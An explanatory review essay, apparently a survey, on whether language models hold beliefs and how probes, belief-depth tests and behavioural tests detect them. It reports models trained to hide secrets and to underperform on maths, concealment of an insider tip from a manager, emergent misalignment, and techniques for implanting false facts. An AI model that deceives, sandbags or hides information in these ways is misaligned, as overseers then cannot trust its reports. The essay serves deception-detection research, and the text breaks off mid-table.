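| One conversation | Statements placed inside that conversation | The belief changes in that conversation only |
| A persona in one conversation | The parts where that persona is speaking | The belief changes, but a new persona would be a new believer |
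| A persona in all its conversations | The same persona in many conversations | One believer may now hold contradictory beliefs |

Beckmann and Butlin accept the contradiction in the last row. People believe different things at different times because they have had different experiences, and Beckmann and Butlin find it no stranger for separate branches of one mind to do the same.

Even within a conversation, it matters which tokens a probe is applied to. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation that gradually led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They tracked its activations along a direction that runs from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. Holding the model near the assistant end while it wrote its replies hardly affected the readings on the user's messages. They infer that the direction represents the user during those messages. If truth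 directions work the same way, a probe applied to the user's words might measure what the model thinks the user believes.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited only the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant end. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. So the persona depends partly on activations from earlier turns. Both experiments are small, but they suggest that a probe that doesn't account for which persona is speaking could mix up the beliefs of two personas.

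### Does a model playing Darwin believe in the aether?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether having a model play a character changes a truth probe's scores. They used two kinds of false statement. Some were widely accepted in the character's time, such as the claim, for Darwin in 1882, that an invisible aether transmits light waves. Others covered similar topics, but the character would already have known they were false. A probe that tracks truth should give both kinds low scores. If the character's beliefs affect the scores, the claims accepted in the character's time should score higher than the others.

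There were 15 characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and a generic Athenian chronicler, with 120 statements of each kind for each. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models their roles in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character and the limits of their knowledge
- up to 32 autobiographical questions and answers that never named the character
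- training on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about themselves

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model in a narrow harmful behaviour makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. They used bad medical advice as the harmful behaviour.

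Llama usually answered questions about its identity in character. It did so every time with the descriptive prompt and 98% of the time after training on in-character answers, but only 50% of the time with 32 questions and answers.

The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They trained new probes for each model whose weights had changed. To test behaviour, they had the model assert a false claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

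| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the model talked like Darwin but usually gave up his mistaken beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as him. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because 65% of the time the model stood by true claims that people of Darwin's time accepted. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, after which the model defended the false beliefs of the time in 62% of cases, compared with 13.5% for claims that people then knew to be false. It also became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths.

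The last row of the table is not quite comparable with the others because it concerns different claims. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the two behavioural figures cover 13 categories of falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues did find that emergent misalignment still had larger effects than character training when both used the same recipe and amount of training. They also cite the turn in the truth direction after emergent misalignment, which left a cosine of 0.58 between the old and new directions (1 means no change and 0 means a right angle). But Open Character Training turned it further, to a cosine of 0.40, while raising the scores less, so the amount of turning is a poor measure of how deeply a model's beliefs have changed.

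Role-play had some effect on the probes. With all four methods, the original probe's scores fell less for claims that people in the character's era believed than for claims they knew to be false. With the prompt, this held for all 15 characters. But when the researchers retrained the probe on the models trained on in-character answers, the difference disappeared (−0.03). After Open Character Training it was 0.20.

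Someone who thinks that Darwin, the character, holds the belief could object that a probe trained on modern facts would not find it. The study gives this objection some support, because a different probe could separate what people of the era believed from what they knew to be false, along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the era's beliefs, although this probe may only be detecting how plausible a falsehood sounds. The behavioural results are harder to explain away, because the character gives up the aether as soon as someone mentions experts and so doesn't seem to have believed in it very firmly.

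When a model plays Darwin, the modern beliefs that persist might belong to the network or to the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin favour the view that shallow roles sit on top of deeper personas. They cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model made to adopt the character more deeply does not. Sturgeon and colleagues' statements can't distinguish the Assistant's beliefs from the network's, because both presumably reject the aether.

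### Readings that change sides

Lampinen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their probe's readings reversed during conversations about consciousness and chakras. In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B played both sides of a debate between two language models about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

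Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect on Gemma as a conversation it had taken part in, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' view that Gemma was playing a role. The changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may persist in better models.

The debate is hard to explain if the conversation holds the belief, because that belief would have to change every turn. It is simpler to say that two speakers each held a steady opinion. Beckmann and Butlin accordingly cite Lampinen and colleagues' results as evidence that truth readings depend on the persona. They mention a similar result for preferences, where a single direction responded strongly to creative writing when the model was the Assistant and to writing phishing emails when it was a malicious persona.

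Playing Darwin may have changed little because most of the 120 statements concerned things he had not been discussing. Lampinen and colleagues' readings reversed only for the topic under discussion. A direct test would have the model argue for the aether as Darwin for ten turns, then compare its readings for the aether with those for other Victorian mistakes. The studies also differed in where they took their readings. Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own "Yes" or "No", while Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message, where the model might have been representing someone else's view. This is a less promising explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results from a method that puts statements in the model's own turn.

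### Belief and acceptance

A model that says the aether exists while playing Darwin, then drops the claim when challenged, resembles a barrister who proceeds as if a client were innocent. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this idea of acceptance, which means treating something as true without necessarily believing it. Friedman and Duede use it to argue that a probe trained on a fixed list of statements can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Their objection is convincing for probes trained in the usual way, but it doesn't rule out a better probe. They say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. The following invented experiment shows what such a dataset might look like.

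A model plans routes for a delivery company, and has to decide whether to rely on a bridge being open. If it relies on the bridge and is right, the company gains B. If it is wrong, the company loses C. With a credence of p that the bridge is open, relying on it is worthwhile when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0, or p > C/(B + C)

If B and C are both $1, the model should rely on the bridge when its credence is above 0.5. If C is $19 instead, the threshold is 0.95. The researcher separately varies C and the age of the report about the bridge.

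| Report | Cost of a mistake | Credence that the bridge is open | Accepts that it is open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This morning's | $1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| This morning's | $19 | 0.8 | No |
| Last month's | $1 | 0.4 | No |
| Last month's | $19 | 0.4 | No |

The researcher then reads the candidate state at the same sentence, "The bridge is open", in all four cases. The state behaves like a belief if the reading changes with the report but not with the stakes, and like acceptance if the reading drops when only the stakes rise.

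The prompt must raise the stakes without giving the model any evidence about the bridge. A warning that a mistake would be disastrous might suggest that someone has reason to worry, so the prompt should say that the stakes were set at random. It would also help to add a case in which the user says, "Assume for planning purposes that the bridge is open." That should change what the model accepts but not its credence.

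Smolin and Wilder did something like the stakes half of this experiment, using only outputs. They told models to act above a certain probability, stated how bad different mistakes would be, or offered a bet. An instruction to act above 33%, for example, should have the same effect as one that counts a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the strongest models, one number per case predicted decisions well, even for a way of stating the stakes that the researchers had left out when fitting their formula. One would expect this if the models had a credence that stayed the same while the stakes changed. Probe readings on the same prompts would show whether a truth direction also stays the same.

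### Beliefs that depend on the context

Besides acceptance, another possibility is that a model's beliefs are fragmented, as Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga think people's beliefs are. A model that affirms the aether as Darwin and denies it as the Assistant would then have two fragments, and its inconsistency would no longer show that it had no beliefs. Friedman and Duede point out that probes would struggle to reveal fragmentation, because each context could bring out a different belief.

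A theory that divides a model's beliefs into fragments can explain any set of answers if it uses enough of them. Suppose a researcher asks the same yes-or-no question in 40 different prompts. With a separate fragment for each prompt, the theory fits all of the roughly one trillion (2⁴⁰) possible patterns of answers, so it predicts nothing. If there are only two fragments, and the researcher decides in advance which prompts belong to each, the theory fits only four patterns and could easily turn out to be wrong. Goldstein and Lederman's approach similarly forbids dividing a system too finely in order to make each part look rational.

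A fragment's beliefs also have to guide reasoning within its own context. The student who forgets a physics formula when fixing a bicycle can still use it throughout an exam. After training on in-character answers, the model playing Darwin reasoned from the mistakes of Darwin's era only about a third of the time, so calling them a Darwin fragment's beliefs explains little. After Open Character Training it did so 70% of the time, which makes the description more useful.

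This question would be easier to settle if models had only a few fragments. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that prompted models to play 275 roles. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 to do so in Llama 3.3 70B. Roles can still vary continuously along a few directions, so Beckmann and Butlin also look for separate regions that a model tends to enter and stay in. They find partial evidence for three, corresponding to the helpful assistant, a malicious persona and a persona that claims to be conscious.

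In Lampinen and colleagues' debate, anyone who knows whose turn it is can predict which way the probe's readings will go. The fragments view therefore passes the test there, but so does the view that the debate has two believers. Both predict the same readings, and the choice between them may be largely verbal. Either way, a researcher has to know who is speaking to interpret the probe. The chakra conversation is harder for the fragments view, because the speaker stayed the same and researchers had to measure which subjects had changed.

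## Three proposed standards compared

Something other than a belief can pass almost any single test for belief, so several researchers have proposed testing for more than one property at once. Herrmann and Levinstein start with a state inside the model and assess it against four criteria. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with a false claim they have taught a model and measure how far the model treats it like the rest of its knowledge. Smolin and Wilder start with a model's outputs and ask whether a degree of belief would predict them.

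### Four criteria at once

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together because none of them is enough alone. A state that tracks sentence length is uniform, since it works the same way in every subject, but it has nothing to do with truth. A state that makes the model reply in French meets the use requirement, since it affects almost everything the model writes, but nobody would call it a belief. The earlier examples of a fictional detective's opinions and of what experts accept show the same for coherence and accuracy.

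Requiring accuracy as well rules out sentence length, the French switch and the detective (if he is often wrong). Expert opinion is harder to rule out, because a model might use it to answer questions on every subject. The four criteria together therefore narrow the candidates, but a state that meets all of them might still not be a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four as matters of degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and theories that assume coherence are still useful for understanding people. The better a state meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. But they give no weights and no minimum scores, and these can decide the outcome. Suppose researchers scored two candidate states in the same model (the numbers are invented):

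| Candidate | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use | Plain average | Average counting accuracy and uniformity twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

B ranks first on a plain average, and A ranks first on the weighted one. If each score had to reach 0.5, only B would qualify, and neither would at 0.65.

How much weight each criterion deserves depends partly on what the researcher wants. Herrmann and Levinstein want the state to play the role of a belief inside the model and to be useful to people. They would not count a state that played this role if nobody could measure it. The use criterion mainly serves the first aim, and uniformity the second. A researcher who wants to read a model's opinions on unfamiliar subjects has reason to insist on uniformity, while one who only wants to know whether the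 model has beliefs can give it less weight.

The criteria also apply only at a single moment. People expect beliefs to stay mostly stable from day to day and to change in response to evidence, as they do under Bayes' rule. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require this while training is changing a model's weights. They think it may be reasonable to require it within a conversation, but they left the question open in 2024, partly because nobody had sophisticated ways to measure how a model's beliefs at different times were related.

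The chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues studied shows why this gap matters. A probe whose readings reverse on only one subject could score well overall both before and after the conversation, and only a rule about change over time would reveal the reversal.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They used controlled linear probes on activations and on single attention heads, the units within a layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on diverse data produced truth directions consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional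 attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, including an undemanding form of functionalism.

This is better evidence than a good score on any one criterion. How much better depends on the missing thresholds, since people can reasonably disagree about whether moderate coherence is enough. The uniformity result would be more convincing if the probes also succeeded on subjects they weren't trained on.

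### How deeply a model believes what someone has taught it

Researchers who study a model's existing beliefs don't know what those beliefs are. Slocum and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a false fact, trying to make a model believe it, and checking the results. They call what they measure "belief depth", and it has three parts:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it
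- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and challenge
- **Internal resemblance:** whether the model's activations for the fact look like those for things it learned in ordinary training

One of their false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test generality, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

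The researchers taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, by three methods. The simplest was a prompt. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second method was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, as the Eiffel Tower edit did. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact for granted. The researchers then train the target model to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

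| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often gives it up | Usually |
| Direct edit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

How implausible a fact was mattered as much as the method. Some facts were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others changed a real event from before that date, such as a golfer's decision about joining a new league. "Subtle" falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, sounded plausible but conflicted with technical knowledge. "Egregious" ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. Training on documents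 worked well for most facts of the first three kinds but was much less reliable for the egregious ones.

A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. When the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel's term "in-between believing" describes this model better than "believes" or "does not believe".

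Slocum and colleagues taught six false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and asked it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their four methods for making it think longer consistently weakened the false beliefs. They also told a model without this training to pretend that a false claim was true. It answered direct questions as if it believed the claim, but did badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. So the trained models were probably not just pretending.

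The prompted models gave conflicting results. The internal test required a truth probe on a model's activations to classify the false fact as true and the real fact as false. Prompted facts usually passed, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues infer from these reversals that the underlying belief had not changed. If they are right, the probe was detecting something like what the prompt implied, as Ding and Zhang's probes seem to have done with the imaginary worlds.

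Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder internal test. They taught a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they had taught it nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements in 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe correctly classified most of the false facts as false. It missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so probes of this kind could not distinguish the missed facts from real knowledge.

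A probe that can pick out a false fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probe had partly learned to detect how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A person may likewise remember that one fact came from school and another from a very odd book, and believe both.

### What belief depth leaves out

Belief depth compares a taught fact with a model's ordinary knowledge. A high score shows that the two are alike, but not that either is a belief. Someone who denies that models have beliefs could accept every result and say that training on documents just adds more information of the usual sort. The comparison is still useful to everyone else, because a taught fact that fails it is a poor candidate for belief under almost any theory.

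Another concern is how the models came to hold these facts. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and credible, fictional, or missing. This did not affect how well the models adopted the facts, but it did matter whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the fact clearly. A careful person would give more weight to a known expert than to an anonymous author, so the models seem to respond more to repetition than to evidence. People also come to believe some things by hearing them often, though, so this counts against the models' rationality more than against their having a belief.

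Training a model on a false fact may also make probes less reliable. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true and false statements became harder to separate with a linear probe after such training. If true and false statements look more alike to a probe, the false fact will resemble real knowledge more closely whether or not the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues checked that their ordinary probes still worked on simple true and false statements, which makes this a less likely explanation of their results.

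*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* calls measurement the core problem in this kind of work, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than "crisp beliefs we can easily check". The results for gravity and for prompted facts support this. The three parts of belief depth can disagree, and Slocum and colleagues, like Herrmann and Levinstein, do not say how to combine them. Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar mismatch between behaviour and probe readings when they adapted these tests for role-play.

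Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to give facts stated in the prompt the same depth as facts learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they added a prompt with its fact in a special tag. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model was still more likely to give up these facts under pressure than a model trained on documents about a single fact.

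They also estimated which words the activations were pushing the model towards, and counted how many were words like "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, there were many more of these words when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, false facts produced about as few of them as true facts did.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. Scores rose again but became harder to interpret, because the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Scores on any standard in this field would become harder to interpret in the same way if developers trained models to meet it.

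### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder leave activations out altogether. Three of their 16 questions about each case asked how likely something was, such as that a patient has kidney disease. The model had to answer with a number, with one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision. The other 12 asked for decisions at four levels of caution, each described in three equivalent ways. At one level, for example, the model had to decide

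- whether to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- whether to accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- whether to screen the patient if missing a case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm

The bet is worth taking when the model's credence is above 20%, so all three versions should get the same answer. The other levels correspond to 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

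The hypothesis is that a single number z underlies all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no question, the log-odds of "yes" are a + b × (log-odds of z), with b > 0, as in the kidney example earlier. Stated probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean z and variance z(1 − z)/(φ + 1), so a higher φ means less spread around z. If z is 0.2 and φ is 15, the stated probabilities typically fall within about 0.1 of z.

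Because b must be positive, a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. Without some restriction, one number could encode any set of answers. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.0110 could stand for "no, yes, yes, no". Of the 4,096 possible patterns of answers to the 12 questions about caution, a model that followed the instructions perfectly could give only five, depending on where its credence fell among the four levels. Smolin and Wilder allow for some randomness, and they fit a and b separately for each question, so a model that is too cautious about bets can still pass.

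Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, explains that being predictable is not enough for having beliefs, since a traffic light is perfectly predictable and believes nothing. The predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, because one can explain any behaviour by supposing strange enough beliefs and desires.

To test the hypothesis, Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from some of the 500 cases in each domain and held back others. In the held-back cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases with the 80% to 95% success mentioned earlier (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Weaker models did much worse.

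The predictions also held up in a domain not used to estimate the curves, where they still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the strongest models. A researcher who wants a quick measurement may not need 16 questions, because for the best models the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment with interrupted reasoning tested whether z belongs to a model or to one run of it. They gave 30 cases in each domain to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they sampled five separate passages of reasoning and asked for a probability five times from the end of each passage. The passage typically accounted for about half the variation in answers to the same case. If a model's view depended only on its weights and the case, it would not matter which passage an answer followed.

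In a related test, answers from one passage helped predict decisions made after a different passage, but answers from the same passage usually predicted them better. Each model's views therefore start out similar across runs and diverge as it reasons. Neither model was among the strongest that Smolin and Wilder tested, and stronger ones may vary less.

A sceptic can object that the test is too easy. A spreadsheet that calculates each patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compares it with each threshold, would pass the kidney test perfectly. Dennett would reply that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to the spreadsheet, because the formula predicts its output just as well. No comparably simple formula covers kidney disease, Werewolf and social science at once, so the case for attributing beliefs to a model gets stronger with more domains. But all three domains involve a decision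 about a single yes-or-no question, and Smolin and Wilder say other kinds of task still need testing.

### Should the search start with behaviour?

Friedman and Duede think it should. They borrow their main argument from neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight, or even that feathers are useful for flying. Similarly, researchers had carefully mapped how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but they had to watch the fish hunt to learn that those signals come mostly from other fish and that prey produce much narrower ones. When the researchers tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

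On this view, a language model's environment is a conversation. Researchers can change the model's weights or standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much earlier text it sees. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study in which Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed their choices, such as which utensils to use. After the models had read or debated more about the issue, their stated opinions shifted significantly, and their choices also shifted. This matters to anyone who relies on a model over a long conversation, whether or not the opinions are real beliefs.

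Friedman and Duede also want "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Testing a truth probe on settled facts is not severe, because a probe for what experts accept would also score high. Predicting decisions in an unfamiliar domain comes closer, because a model with no consistent view of each case would probably fail.

The main reply is that behaviour alone may not reveal deception. Suppose a model has a credence of p that a Werewolf player is the hidden enemy, but answers all 16 questions as if its credence were 1 − p. The log-odds of 1 − p are the log-odds of p with the sign reversed, so Smolin and Wilder's method would set z to 1 − p and predict the model's answers just as accurately. People would notice if the model did this in every game, because it would nearly always be wrong, but they probably wouldn't notice if it did this in five games out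 of 500.

Herrmann and Levinstein likewise doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Sutradhar and Roger take a similar view of facts about the model's own situation. When such a fact changes the model's behaviour, they do not claim that the model believes it, because the model may only be going along with what it has read.

Friedman and Duede concede that models' self-reports are often misleading, and that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. They answer that tests should allow for this, and that researchers should not assume behaviour in one setting will carry over to another. This is sensible, but a lie detector is most useful in the settings that nobody has been able to test. The more modest version of their proposal survives this objection. As Smolin and Wilder say, studying behaviour specifies what a search inside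 the network should explain. A team could infer z from a model's answers and then look for a state that tracks it.

### Four imagined models

Applying the three standards to the same cases shows where they disagree.

| Imagined model | Four criteria | Belief depth | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves consistently but has no single truth direction | Beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like state | Passes on behaviour, unclear on internal resemblance | Has beliefs |
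| Has an accurate truth direction that its output ignores | The direction is not a belief | Fails on behaviour | The direction is irrelevant |
| Holds a stable falsehood that researchers taught it | Believes it | Believes it deeply | Believes it |
| Holds an opinion for one conversation | Can believe it at that moment | Depends on how it responds to challenge | That run of the model believes it |

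**No single truth direction.** This model gives sensible odds, plans good journeys and never contradicts itself, but it stores truth about medicine, geography and arithmetic in unrelated ways. It lacks only uniformity, which is mainly a convenience for researchers. Denying that it has beliefs for that reason would be like denying that a book has a plot because one can't read its language. For someone building a lie detector, though, the practical result is the same as if the model had no beliefs, because a probe trained on geography would be useless for medicine.

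Suppose a probe correctly classifies 97% of statements about drug interactions as true or false, but changing the activations along its direction never affects what the model says or does. The direction fails the use standard, however accurate the probe is. The model could still pass the behavioural test for a belief, even one that contradicts the probe, if its answers were consistent with each other.

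If a probe finds the correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one, the model might be lying, or it might not be using the information that the probe found. Interventions can separate these two cases, unlike a test based only on outputs. A liar relies on what it believes is true in order to avoid saying it, so changing that belief should change the lie. If changing the information that the probe found doesn't change the answer, the model isn't using it.

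**A taught falsehood.** Suppose a model has learned from documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F, and it defends this in an argument. All three standards would count this as a belief. Even the accuracy standard allows it, because a state only has to be mostly right, and one mistake among thousands of true readings hardly matters. If researchers taught the model falsehoods about nearly everything, its state would fail on accuracy but could still pass all the tests of belief depth, which don't measure whether a fact is true. Herrmann and Levinstein would consider requiring reasonableness instead of accuracy in this kind of case.

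**A belief held for one conversation.** A user tells a delivery-planning model that a bridge has closed. The model changes its routes, warns a driver and revises its fuel estimate, but in the next conversation it has no information about the closure. The four criteria don't rule this out as a belief, because none of them requires a belief to last for a minimum time. Researchers using the behavioural test can attribute the belief to a single run, as the branching experiment already suggests they should.

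Belief depth gives the least satisfactory result. If the user later says that the traffic authority lists the bridge as open, the model should revise its answer, but a robustness test would then mark its belief as shallow. A model that kept saying the bridge was closed would score higher despite being less reasonable. The test would be fairer if it varied the quality of the challenge, since an official notice should affect a belief a lot and a bare "Are you sure?" very little.

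## Testing a belief detector without knowing what the model believes

Nobody has a list of a model's real beliefs, which makes lie detectors particularly hard to test. A lie is commonly defined as a statement that its speaker believes to be false. To count a detector's mistakes, researchers must first label each statement as a lie or an honest answer. That requires knowing what the model believed when it made the statement, which is what they wanted to learn from the detector.

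### One detector, three error rates

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, some of them under pressure to lie, and that for once we know its beliefs. Detector A is fairly good at picking out statements that the model disbelieves. Detector B flags every false answer and nothing else. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Answers | Number | A flags | B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the model believes they are false | 30 | 27 | 30 |
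| False, but the model has always believed them | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| False, but the prompt has convinced the model of them | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| True, and the model believes them | 40 | 2 | 0 |

Researchers can't see what a model believes, so they need another way to decide which of its answers are lies. They could count every false answer as a lie, or every answer that contradicts what the model says when asked the same question neutrally.

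| What counts as a lie | Lies | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | 60 | 32% | 0% |
| The answer contradicts the model's neutral answer | 40 | 16% | 20% |
| The model believes the answer is false | 30 | 8% | 30% |

B goes from perfect to no better than a detector that never flags anything, even though neither detector has changed. A researcher who used truth as the label would reject the better detector. The neutral question is a better substitute, but it fails whenever the prompt changes what the model believes, and it would also miss a lie that the model tells in both settings.

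### Reflexes, roles and changed minds

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, argues that researchers currently lack the labelled examples they need to test such a detector. It is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player does this by bluffing, because the bluff depends on what the other players will think. A stick insect, by contrast, misleads birds just by its shape, and a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens the door. A detector that recognises the poker player's kind of deception might miss the dog's, so a test that mixes them could give a confusing score.

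One way to tell whether a model is trying to deceive someone or acting from habit is to change what that person knows. If the model is just as inclined to conceal a fact from someone who already knows it, it is probably acting from habit. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran a test of this sort on two models playing a trading system that had acted on inside information. Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealing the tip from its manager, Amy, was 33 percentage points stronger when she didn't already know about it. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the difference was 13 points. The models' answers therefore depended partly on whether the report could mislead her. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when questions were framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when they were framed negatively.

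Even then, the model may only be acting. In one scenario that Smith and colleagues examined, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also wrote stage directions for itself, such as "I snap to attention". When the researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest even if the model was playing a role and not trying to deceive anyone.

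Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. In the benchmark's scenarios, by contrast, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. They suggest the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake and belongs in the third row of the invented example.

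They considered several ways around these problems. If researchers look for lies instead of deception, they don't need to establish a motive, but they still need to know what the model believes. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which gives a clear label. But a detector that succeeds on those cases may be responding to the words, and might miss a lie that the model never spells out. Implanting a false fact doesn't help much either, because researchers then have to check whether the model believes it. Agents may offer better evidence, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

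### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built two tests with these difficulties in mind. They compared four detectors:

- a judge, which is another language model that reads the whole exchange, including any written reasoning
- an answer probe, which reads the activations while the model gives its answer
- a follow-up probe, which reads the activations when the model replies yes or no to "did you lie?"
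- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a telltale pattern in the probabilities of the replies

The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it labels as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

For the first test, Cooney and colleagues told 31 open models to lie or be honest about trivia. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, taking a correct answer as evidence that the model believed it. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They suggest that a model's representation of its own honesty is easier to read in more capable models.

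That may be right, but other explanations are possible. A more capable model may have firmer beliefs about trivia, which would make the labels more accurate. The judge also needs written reasoning to read, and its four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on older models that don't reason in writing before they answer. All but one of its other scores were at least 0.85.

The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. Some underperformed on maths questions in English. Others treated the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The models discussed these secrets in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers. The researchers discarded any exchange in which the reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

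But training had included reasoning of this kind, so it too might have been a habit. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave some of the models unfamiliar tasks that drew on the secret indirectly. One was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where a woman would write "contente" and a man "content". The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. An earlier model that another team had trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

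This is better evidence of belief than most earlier tests offered, and the detectors that don't read reasoning did much worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
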